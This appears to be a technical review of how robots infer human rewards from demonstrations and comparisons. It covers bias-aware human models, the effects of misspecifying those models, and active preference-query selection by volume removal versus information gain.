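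These results are preliminary, and in both cases the learner that performed best was the one whose assumptions matched how the researchers had generated the answers. The simulated users were also given all 50 outcomes and their probabilities, whereas preference queries often show one fixed trajectory per option. A person who watches two clips of a robot passing safely sees no risk to exaggerate. To use prospect theory, the robot would have to show how likely each outcome is when it asks its questions.

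### Sensible decisions from faulty memories

Prospect theory describes how people treat probabilities but not why. One possible explanation is resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of their limited time, memory and computation. Ho and Griffiths favour it because it could be as general as expected utility theory. Once an engineer specifies a person's limits, the person's behaviour in every task follows from the same principle.

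*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a simulated user who forgets. The user walks through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the reward is at the end of whichever arm contains a matching object. The reward shrinks with time. At each step, each memory of seeing the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The user forms a belief about the goal from the remaining memories and chooses well given that belief.

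A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right arm. With θ = 0.4, the user lingers to collect more sightings. A single sighting survives three steps only 22% of the time, but at least one of three survives 52% of the time. With θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgets before reaching the turn and goes back to check. With θ = 1, looking doesn't help, so the user guesses. A Boltzmann model that assumes perfect memory could only treat the trip back to check as a random error.

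The robot sees the user's moves but has to infer both θ and what the user remembers. It uses a nested particle filter, which represents probabilities with weighted guesses. Each guess about θ has its own set of possible user memories. After every move, the robot lets these memories decay at the guessed rate and works out what a user with those memories would believe. It then gives more weight to the guesses under which the observed move was likely. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.009, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. A simulated assistant that used these estimates left alone users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and mostly told the most forgetful ones what to do.

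The simulated users forgot exactly as the robot's memory model predicted, and the robot was given the maze and the reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. They also didn't try to infer the reward at the same time, which would be much harder. If the reward is unknown, a trip back to the ball could mean either that the user forgot it or that they like it.

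### Near-copies and habits

Roboticists have also fixed faults in the Boltzmann model without adding psychology of memory or risk. One fault, seen earlier with the driver who had three equally good routes, is that the prediction depends on how the designer counts the options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case. If there is one path on the left and an equally good one on the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If the designer adds two near-copies of the right-hand path, the probability of going left drops to 25%, although the person's situation has hardly changed. A robot arm always has this problem, because every movement it can make has countless near-copies, and some movements have more than others.

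Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's share by the number of trajectories like it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, and s is a similarity score that is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls towards zero as their features become more different. The three right-hand paths each have a sum of about 3, so together they count as one option, and the probability of going left stays at about 50%.

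Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people. In a group that saw one path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would choose the left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the observed 41%. But with 37 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, so the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

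LESS makes a smaller difference on a real robot arm. A seven-jointed arm has too many possible movements to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people demonstrate how to carry a coffee mug and repeated the inference with different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the noisy-rationality model from a single demonstration, as long as the samples contained no more than 100 alternatives. With 300 or more, there was no difference. When the researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the noisy-rationality model at the smallest sample size. Consistent results also don't show that the robot learned the right reward, because nobody knew what that was.

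The other fault concerns habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the robot already knows the reward function, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to policies instead:

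P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

A policy π is a rule for what to do in every situation, and J(π) is the average total reward from following it. Someone who follows one policy throughout will repeat their mistakes, so the robot can use Bayes' rule to learn which policy they follow and predict that they will take route A.

The researchers tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance, even though the goal of the game is obvious and the researchers gave the model the correct reward. The policy model had seen no human data before each episode began, and each episode lasted less than three minutes, but it did almost as well as a neural network trained on recordings of other players.

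There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network that turns random numbers into policies, which they trained separately for each kitchen. They expect the model to improve reward learning, but left that to future work. One difficulty is that someone who takes route A for four days might do so out of habit or because they like it. Laidlaw and Dragan gave the robot the person's reward function in their experiments, so it did not have to tell these apart.

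### Judging the decision or the outcome

Comparisons raise a question that demonstrations don't, which is what people look at when they judge a clip. The usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a clip is the reward that its decisions gave up. When chance plays no part,

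regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the value from the Bellman equation, the most reward obtainable from that point on. The Boltzmann formula then applies to regret, so clips with less regret are more likely to win.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2 points, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models agree in a deterministic environment if both clips start in the same place and run to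 the end of the task, so the choice of model matters most for the short excerpts that researchers often show people.

Summed reward also leaves an ambiguity that more comparisons can't resolve. If a vehicle gained 1 point for every step instead of losing 1, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, so people's answers would stay the same. But the vehicle should then avoid its goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues proved that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

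They also had online workers compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better deliveries. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to understand how every action affects what happens next, and proposes a compromise between the two models. This objection is stronger for a robot arm than for a simple grid with a points system, since someone who doesn't know how far the arm can reach can't tell whether it took the best path available.

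*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems built on summed reward work even if people judge by regret. Such a system learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse one. An agent that treats advantages as rewards still behaves optimally, because the highest total it can get is zero, which it reaches by always taking the best action. But if estimation errors push some advantages above zero, a loop of actions can have a positive total, and the agent may keep repeating it.

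However, the main reason to learn a reward function is that a robot can reuse it in new settings, and advantages are a poor substitute there. They depend on what each action leads to, so a robot that has learned the advantages for one desk can't reuse them when somebody moves the laptop.

### Learning the model from data

An engineer could also skip theory and train a neural network on human decisions. Ho and Griffiths describe how this approach has performed on choices between pairs of gambles. In a 2015 competition, researchers had 90 pairs to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. Peterson and colleagues (2021) analysed decisions about more than 10,000 pairs. With this much data, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than any existing psychological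 theory, but a model that mixed classic theories did equally well and needed much less data.

So theory can substitute for data, which matters in robotics because nobody has 10,000 examples of one household's decisions. But these networks predict what share of a group will choose each gamble, using 11 numbers that describe the payoffs and probabilities. It isn't clear how to describe a kitchen in that form, and a group average doesn't reveal what one owner wants.

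*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that needs far less data from each person. It is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. ROTE gives a language model a short record of someone's behaviour and prompts it to write many small Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE assumes that the person takes the predicted action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs.

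In one study, ten people acted out ten scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. After watching 20 steps, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as 25 human observers did, and better than the other algorithms tested. It did particularly well on repetitive scripts, but the human observers were much better on some tasks with a goal, such as moving the pink blocks. Because people were following scripts, the study probably overstates how well ROTE, which looks for scripts, predicts human behaviour in general. In a separate test with scripted computer agents, ROTE's programs predicted behaviour in a new layout less accurately than in the original one, but still better than the alternatives.

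ROTE's programs predict actions without reference to what the person wants. ROTE might infer that someone always puts toys on chairs, but not whether they would mind if a robot put the toys in a box. It therefore doesn't provide the likelihood of actions given a reward, which is needed to learn a reward using Bayes' rule.

### Data, speed and transfer

| Model | Data from people | Computation | Transfer to robot tasks |
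|---|---|---|---|
| Biases in the Bellman equation | Enough behaviour to identify each person's biases | One planning problem for every combination of reward and bias | Any task with known rules, but tested only in simulation |
| Prospect theory | Comparisons between risky options | A few extra numbers to estimate | Tasks where people know the risks; tested on simulated pedestrians and users |
| Limited memory | Under 100 observed steps | Slow preparation for each level of memory, then fast enough for live use | Needs a memory model and new preparation for each task |
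| LESS | Ordinary demonstrations | Similarity scores for the sampled trajectories | Tried with real demonstrations on a robot arm |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | None beforehand; adapts within minutes | A neural network to train for each environment | Tested only where the reward was known |
| Regret | Fewer comparisons than summed reward | Optimal values, or an approximation, for each candidate reward | Tasks that people understand well |
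| Networks trained on gambles | Thousands of decision problems | Heavy training, then fast | Little, since few robot tasks look like gambles |
| Behaviour as programs | About 20 observed steps | Slow for the first prediction, fast afterwards | New layouts of the same kind of task, but without a reward |

Only the regret model comes with evidence that a system learned a better reward function from real people's choices, and that evidence is from a grid world with a points system. The Overcooked results show most clearly that Boltzmann rationality can fail to describe people, but they concern predicting people's behavior when the reward is already known.

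Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, so a designer could use a different model for each, such as LESS for demonstrations and regret for comparisons, and still multiply the likelihoods. Both are fairly small changes to the existing formulas. Modelling memory or attitudes to risk takes more work, and seems worthwhile mainly when the designer has reason to think that forgetting or rare dangers drive the behaviour, as they might when a robot helps somebody with dementia or drives through crowds.

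## What goes wrong when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

A person can walk one step to a reward of 1 or ten steps to a reward of R, and they choose the near one. To learn about R from this choice, a robot has to assume how patient the person is. If it assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, the near reward is worth 0.99 and the far one 0.99¹⁰ × R, so it infers that R is below 1/0.99⁹, or about 1.09. But if the person's actual discount factor is 0.5, the choice fits any R below 2⁹, or 512. R could be 100, and the robot would still conclude that the far reward is at most slightly better than the near one.

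Watching the person for longer makes the robot's error worse. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 under the prior, and the robot uses the Boltzmann model with a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 3. Under this model, the person takes the near reward with probability 0.83 if R is 0.5 and 0.08 if R is 2. Seeing one such choice lowers the robot's probability that R is 2 from 0.50 to 0.09, and seeing three lowers it to less than 0.001. But someone with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers the near reward in both cases, so their choice gives almost no evidence about which value is right.

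There is also no single correct discount rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant rate.

### Worse than not learning at all

Chan and colleagues used their altered Bellman equations to measure how much harm such errors do. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, where every action led at random to one of two next situations. Three of the situations each carried a reward with four possible values, which gives the 64 candidate reward functions. The problems were small enough for the robot to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation errors could not distort the results.

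The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. Its score was the log loss, −ln(probability it gave to the true reward function), averaged over many runs. Lower is better, and a robot that never updates its prior scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

When the robot knew the person's bias exactly and had enough data, it learned more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every kind of irrationality tested except loss aversion. That was seven of the eight kinds, counting random slips as one. After 30 steps, the robot had learned most from strong optimism (ω = 3.16), followed by "illusion of control", although at n = 0.1, where people act as if they had *less* control than they do. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and extreme settings often made learning harder, so they don't show that a typical biased person is a better teacher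 than a rational one.

Mutual information explains how a bias can help at all:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, so the formula gives the uncertainty that the behaviour removes. It is large when people who want different things behave differently, but rational people who want different things often behave the same. In an example from a proof by Chan and colleagues, one action is worth θ, which can be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the valuable action, so their choice reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so the rate of mistakes reveals θ. But the robot would need many observations to tell 88% from 95%, and it would have to know β already.

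Short-sighted people could also reveal more about their values than rational people did in a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. In one layout, a rational person always took a detour to a distant reward worth 4, whether the nearer reward was worth 1 or 0. Someone who planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward only if it was worth 1, so their choice revealed its value.

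Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed, so the robot could learn at most 2 bits.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained (bits) | Similarity of learned and true weights (1 = same proportions) | Quality of driving with the learned reward (1 = best) |
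|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function. The more short-sighted drivers overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed. Seeing whether such a driver overtakes would give the robot one bit of information about the reward function if two of the four reward functions led to overtaking, and 0.81 bits if only one did.

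The last two columns come from a separate method that returns a single best-fitting reward function. The researchers started its search at the true weights, which probably made its results look better. Even so, the bottom row shows that a robot with badly wrong weights can drive fairly well in the situation it learned from.

Everything so far assumes that the robot knows the person's bias. Using the wrong model of the person harmed its inferences far more than the biases themselves did. When the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 for everybody, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

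The choice between R = 0.5 and R = 2 shows how this is possible. After seeing the impatient person take the near reward once, the robot assigns the true value a probability of 0.91 if R is 0.5, but only 0.09 if R is 2. The observation should not have changed its belief, but it made the robot confident that R is 0.5, which is wrong half the time. Its average log loss is 1.27, compared with 0.69 for a robot that learned nothing.

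The model doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a robot that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, treating a person who planned a fixed number of steps ahead as one with a low discount factor, or the reverse. Knowing that people are short-sighted seems more important for a designer than knowing exactly how.

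### How much does a small error matter?

Chan and colleagues mostly studied large errors, such as treating a strongly biased person as noisily rational. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the person guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. If it doesn't, more accurate psychological models might never make reward learning safe.

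Their robot uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the reward weights θ that make the observed behaviour most probable and keeps no prior or posterior. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_true(action) × ln[P_true(action) / P_assumed(action)]

D is zero when the model is exactly right and grows as the person does things that the model considers unlikely.

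Their Theorem 2 shows that a slightly wrong model of the person can make the robot badly wrong about θ. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like and whose most likely actions are the ones demonstrated, but for whom the robot's squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible.

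A dial that turns from 0 to 1 illustrates the construction. If θ is near 0, the person likes low settings, and if θ is near 1, they like high ones. The robot sees them turn the dial to 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the robot's model misses a quirk. If θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny sliver around 1 than the model assumes. If the sliver is only a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose it less than a thousandth of the time, so the quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall. Yet it makes a θ near 0 by far the best explanation for the one setting the robot saw.

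This seems too contrived to worry about much. The proof places the quirk exactly where the data fall, which requires knowing the data first. Somebody with a θ near 0 would turn the dial into that narrow range less than once in a thousand times, so the robot would almost never see the demonstration that misleads it. The demonstration counts as likely in the theorem because it is at the highest point of a probability curve, but the peak is so narrow that it contains very little probability. Hong and colleagues make much the same points.

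Theorem 3 is the good news:

average of ‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D

The left side averages over the demonstrations that the person might give, and the right side over the situations they actually visit. The theorem requires both the person and the model to be strongly log-concave. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward weight, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Once an action becomes less attractive as the weight rises, it can't become more attractive as the weight rises further. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

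The bound depends heavily on c. In the cup and laptop example, if keeping the cup away can be worth anything from 0 to 1, c is the smallest value of β² × p × (1 − p) over that range, where p is the chance of keeping the cup away. This makes c 0.41 for β = 3 and 0.0045 for β = 10. With a divergence of 0.01, the bound on the average squared error is 0.05 for β = 3, or an error of about 0.22. For β = 10 the bound is 4.4, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 1. The guarantee is weakest for the most reliable people because their choices barely change when the reward does, which is also why Chan and colleagues' rational people revealed so little.

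Ordinary behaviour can also break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A person who plans well will therefore go up in the first and last ranges but not in the middle one.

The paper also bounds the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is very loose for patient people. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the robot, the bound is 200. The real divergence is presumably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so much of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

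In three grid worlds, the robot had to learn the value of a goal from simulated people who could either try to reach it past lava or settle for a nearer reward of 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the robot had to infer the pad's horizontal position from pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In each test, the error in the robot's estimate of the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person and the robot's model of them.

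In a test with real behaviour, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true person. They then gave the robot different models of that person, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to an exact copy of the network. The more closely the model resembled the network, the more accurately the robot inferred the landing pad's location.

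This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot had only one number to learn, and its model improved by mixing in the right answer, which nobody has outside an experiment. A psychologist's model might instead get better at predicting behaviour but still be wrong about how behaviour depends on the reward. Ghosal and colleagues' extremely short-sighted simulated people were an example.

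### How both papers can be right

Chan and colleagues warn that the standard model can be worse than useless, while Hong and colleagues say that improving the model steadily improves the inferred reward. These claims are compatible. Modeling a short-sighted person as noisily rational is a big error, and Theorem 3 allows big errors in the model to cause big errors in the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues also find that roughly correct models do fairly well, as Hong and colleagues would predict.

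The papers also measure error differently. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, while Hong and colleagues use squared error, which depends only on the distance between the estimate and the truth. Suppose the robot puts 99% of its belief on a value right next to the true one and 1% on the true one. Its squared error is tiny, but its log loss is 4.6, worse than the prior's 4.16 in the random problems.

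Skalse and Abate (2024) object to that distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Doubling every reward moves the weights a long way without changing what the person wants, while a reward function with very small values is close to its exact negative, even though the two favor opposite behavior. They use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order.

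With this measure, they proved that the standard models guarantee nothing if the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount or about what the person's actions lead to. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains an earlier form of both results.

The argument about discounts relies on adding a hidden bonus to the reward. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for every step. For somebody with discount γ, these bonuses cancel out along any path, except for an amount that depends only on where they started. The bonuses therefore don't affect behaviour, and the robot can't tell whether the reward function includes them. At any other discount, part of each bonus remains, in proportion to both the gap between the discounts and the size of Φ. A large enough Φ can therefore outweigh the task's own reward even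 if the gap is only 0.001.

Hong and colleagues' robot avoided this problem because it had only one number to learn, so the reward it inferred could not include a hidden bonus. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, but they acknowledge that restricting the set might avoid the problem if the true reward function stays in it. This supports using a short list of hand-chosen features, as long as those features can express the true reward function.

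The same analysis finds that a wrong β is harmless, because it only rescales the learned reward and leaves the order of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, provided the rescaled weights stay within the range the robot considers. These findings seem to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that overestimating β is harmful. However, Skalse and Abate assume that the robot sees the person's complete behaviour, including how often they make each mistake. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had only five pieces of feedback, so a single mistake counted for much more.

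### What a Bayesian robot should worry about

Theorem 3 covers a robot that keeps one best estimate. It does not cover how a Bayesian robot's degree of confidence affects its actions. Hong and colleagues cite conflicting results from statistics. A 2015 paper showed that two very similar models can lead Bayesian inference to opposite conclusions, while a 2020 paper found that inference is stable if one measures the difference between models in another way.

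*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what statisticians know about inference with a wrong model. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior eventually settles on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Maximum likelihood settles on the same parameters, so with plenty of data something like Theorem 3 probably also applies to the centre of the posterior. But the posterior's width no longer reflects how far off the estimate is likely to be, and collecting more data generally doesn't correct the effect of a wrong likelihood.

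A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, so that each observation counts for less. In the example with two values of R, setting w = 0.2 makes the robot's probability that R is 2 equal to 0.38 after one choice, instead of 0.09. It is 0.20 after three choices and below 0.01 after ten. The robot still becomes confident for no good reason, only more slowly.

Several papers from 2026 work out which errors persist. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a robot that learns from comparisons but has slightly wrong beliefs about the state of the world. One part of its bound on the reward error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, while another scales with the square root of the error in the robot's beliefs. Theorem 3 has the same form because it bounds the *squared* reward error by the divergence. In both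 cases, cutting the model's error to a quarter only halves its contribution to the bound on the reward error.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who don't take in everything about the options they compare. If a designer fits the usual Boltzmann model to their answers, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs the designer showed and how often. That reward can rank an option above one people would prefer on reflection. More answers to the same mix of questions would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

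Some errors fade as the person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work, even when it allowed for people's imperfections, mostly assumed that their behaviour stays fixed, whereas real people improve with practice. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer watches somebody learn by trial and error which of four options gives the best rewards. If the observer misjudges how uncertain the learner was at the start, the resulting errors are largest early on and generally shrink over 2,000 rounds, as the learner's experience outweighs their initial beliefs. The observer in this simulation knew the exact probability of each choice, so a real robot would probably do worse.

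A robot that acts while it learns affects what it sees next. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses this feedback for Bayesian learners in general and finds that their beliefs may never settle. The action that looks best under one belief can produce evidence against that belief, and the action the learner then switches to can produce evidence for it again.

### Options the person never considered

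The robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

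Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids with patches of lava. The person chose the best path from their own list of options, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. Regret is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list instead of the correct one, so it is negative when the wrong list helps. The "best option" in the table is the best one on either list.

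| Robot's list compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

When the person had the best option, giving the robot the wrong list of the person's options made little difference on average. A list that is too long can even help, because the robot correctly concludes that the person's choice beats options they never considered. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same thing from the real list and the robot's list, and each list is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. Designers probably don't err so evenly in practice, and individual cases varied far more than the averages suggest.

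The large errors occur when the robot's list of the person's options contains something better that the person couldn't choose or didn't think of. The worst case had a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad path, and every alternative on it was shorter and had less lava, so the person appeared to have picked the worst path. The robot concluded that they wanted a long walk through lava, when in fact they wanted to avoid it.

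In a less artificial test, the assumption was that people consider only paths that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" usually means. The only path that avoided the lava ended elsewhere. The robot treated that path as one the person had rejected, and the regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should make the list of options too long rather than too short. This makes it less likely that the person's choice is the worst on the list, although the peanut example shows that a long list can still mislead. A longer list can also cause problems for the Boltzmann model, because its predictions change when a designer adds near-copies of an option.

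An error in the robot's model is easiest to catch when the person chooses something that isn't on its list of options. The robot can then detect that the model is wrong and fall back on a safe default behaviour. Freedman and colleagues propose that when a choice is on the list but looks implausible, the robot should ask the person which options they had in mind.

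## How does a robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask and when to act?

A robot that can ask people which options they had in mind can also ask what they want. It usually does this with comparisons, also called preference queries, which can include more than two trajectories. The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that picks its questions at random may have to ask a lot of them. In active preference learning, the robot uses its current uncertainty to pick the questions, by repeating four steps:

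1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, so that more probable ones turn up more often.
2. Score each candidate question, using the human model to work out how likely each answer is under each sampled reward function.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.

The robot plans only one question ahead. Planning the whole series at once would be ideal, but that problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in general.

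### What makes a question good?

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored questions by volume removal. When a person answers, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward function by the likelihood of that answer. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removed. The robot picks the question with the largest expected removal:

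expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

P(answer) is the probability the robot assigns to an answer, averaged over its posterior, and the sum runs over the possible answers. In a simulated driving task, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions.

Volume removal gives a question the highest score when the robot considers every answer equally likely, so a pointless question can score well if its answer is unpredictable. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself achieves the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it finds this one.

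Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which is the mutual information between the reward and the answer. It can be written in terms of the answer's entropy H, measured here in bits:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the reward functions they might have. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. This takes about as long to calculate as volume removal.

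In the cup and laptop example, suppose that β = 3 and that the person is equally likely to care or not care about the laptop. The robot can ask the person to compare two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, or two equally good paths at the same distance from it. It can also ask whether the person would accept a slower path, with a penalty of 0.5, to keep the cup away from the laptop.

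| Question | Chance of choosing the first path if the person cares | Chance if they don't | Volume removed | H(answer) | Average H(answer given reward) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop, or past it? | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Two paths equally far from the laptop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Away but slower, or past it? | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

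Volume removal ranks the useless second question above the first. It also scores the second and third questions equally, because the robot can't predict the answer to either better than chance. Information gain scores the second question zero, because the person would answer it at random. The third question is the best of the three because it includes a trade-off, which gives someone who doesn't care about the laptop a reason to choose the faster path. In the first question, that person has no reason to choose either path.

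### Easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A choice between clearly different speeds is easier to answer and teaches the robot more than a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The closer pair splits the range in half, which would be ideal if people always answered correctly, but nobody can see the difference, so the answer is mostly noise.

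A question that is easy to answer may still tell the robot little. Almost anyone can say whether they want their coffee delivered or spilled on their keyboard, but the robot could have predicted the answer, so the first term is close to zero.

Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, each tested with 100 random reward functions. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports that they gave an average of 3.5 wrong answers instead of 5.3 in a driving task, and 3.3 instead of 5.6 in a task where a robot tosses an object into a basket. When they could also answer "about equal", the average in the driving task fell from 3.5 wrong answers to 1.7, though they used that option 9 times on average.

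The researchers then tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants used the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve used a real Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and one arm. In each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions were easier to answer | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
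| Participants found fewer pairs indistinguishable | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | Not significant |
| Participants preferred the behaviour learned from the answers | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | Not tested |

The last row matters most because it shows that the easier questions also led to behaviour that people liked better. But the study compared information gain only with volume removal. In the simulations, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, so much of the difference in ease may come from volume removal producing unusually hard questions. The participants had also ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers. Someone who hasn't thought about what they want from a robot would probably find the questions harder.

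The method also relies on its model of the person to judge which questions are easy to answer. If the person's true β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 3, the robot expects 0.31 bits of information from the trade-off question but actually gets about 0.01. After one answer in favour of the slower path, it assigns probability 0.82 to the person caring about the laptop, whereas with the true β it would assign only 0.56.

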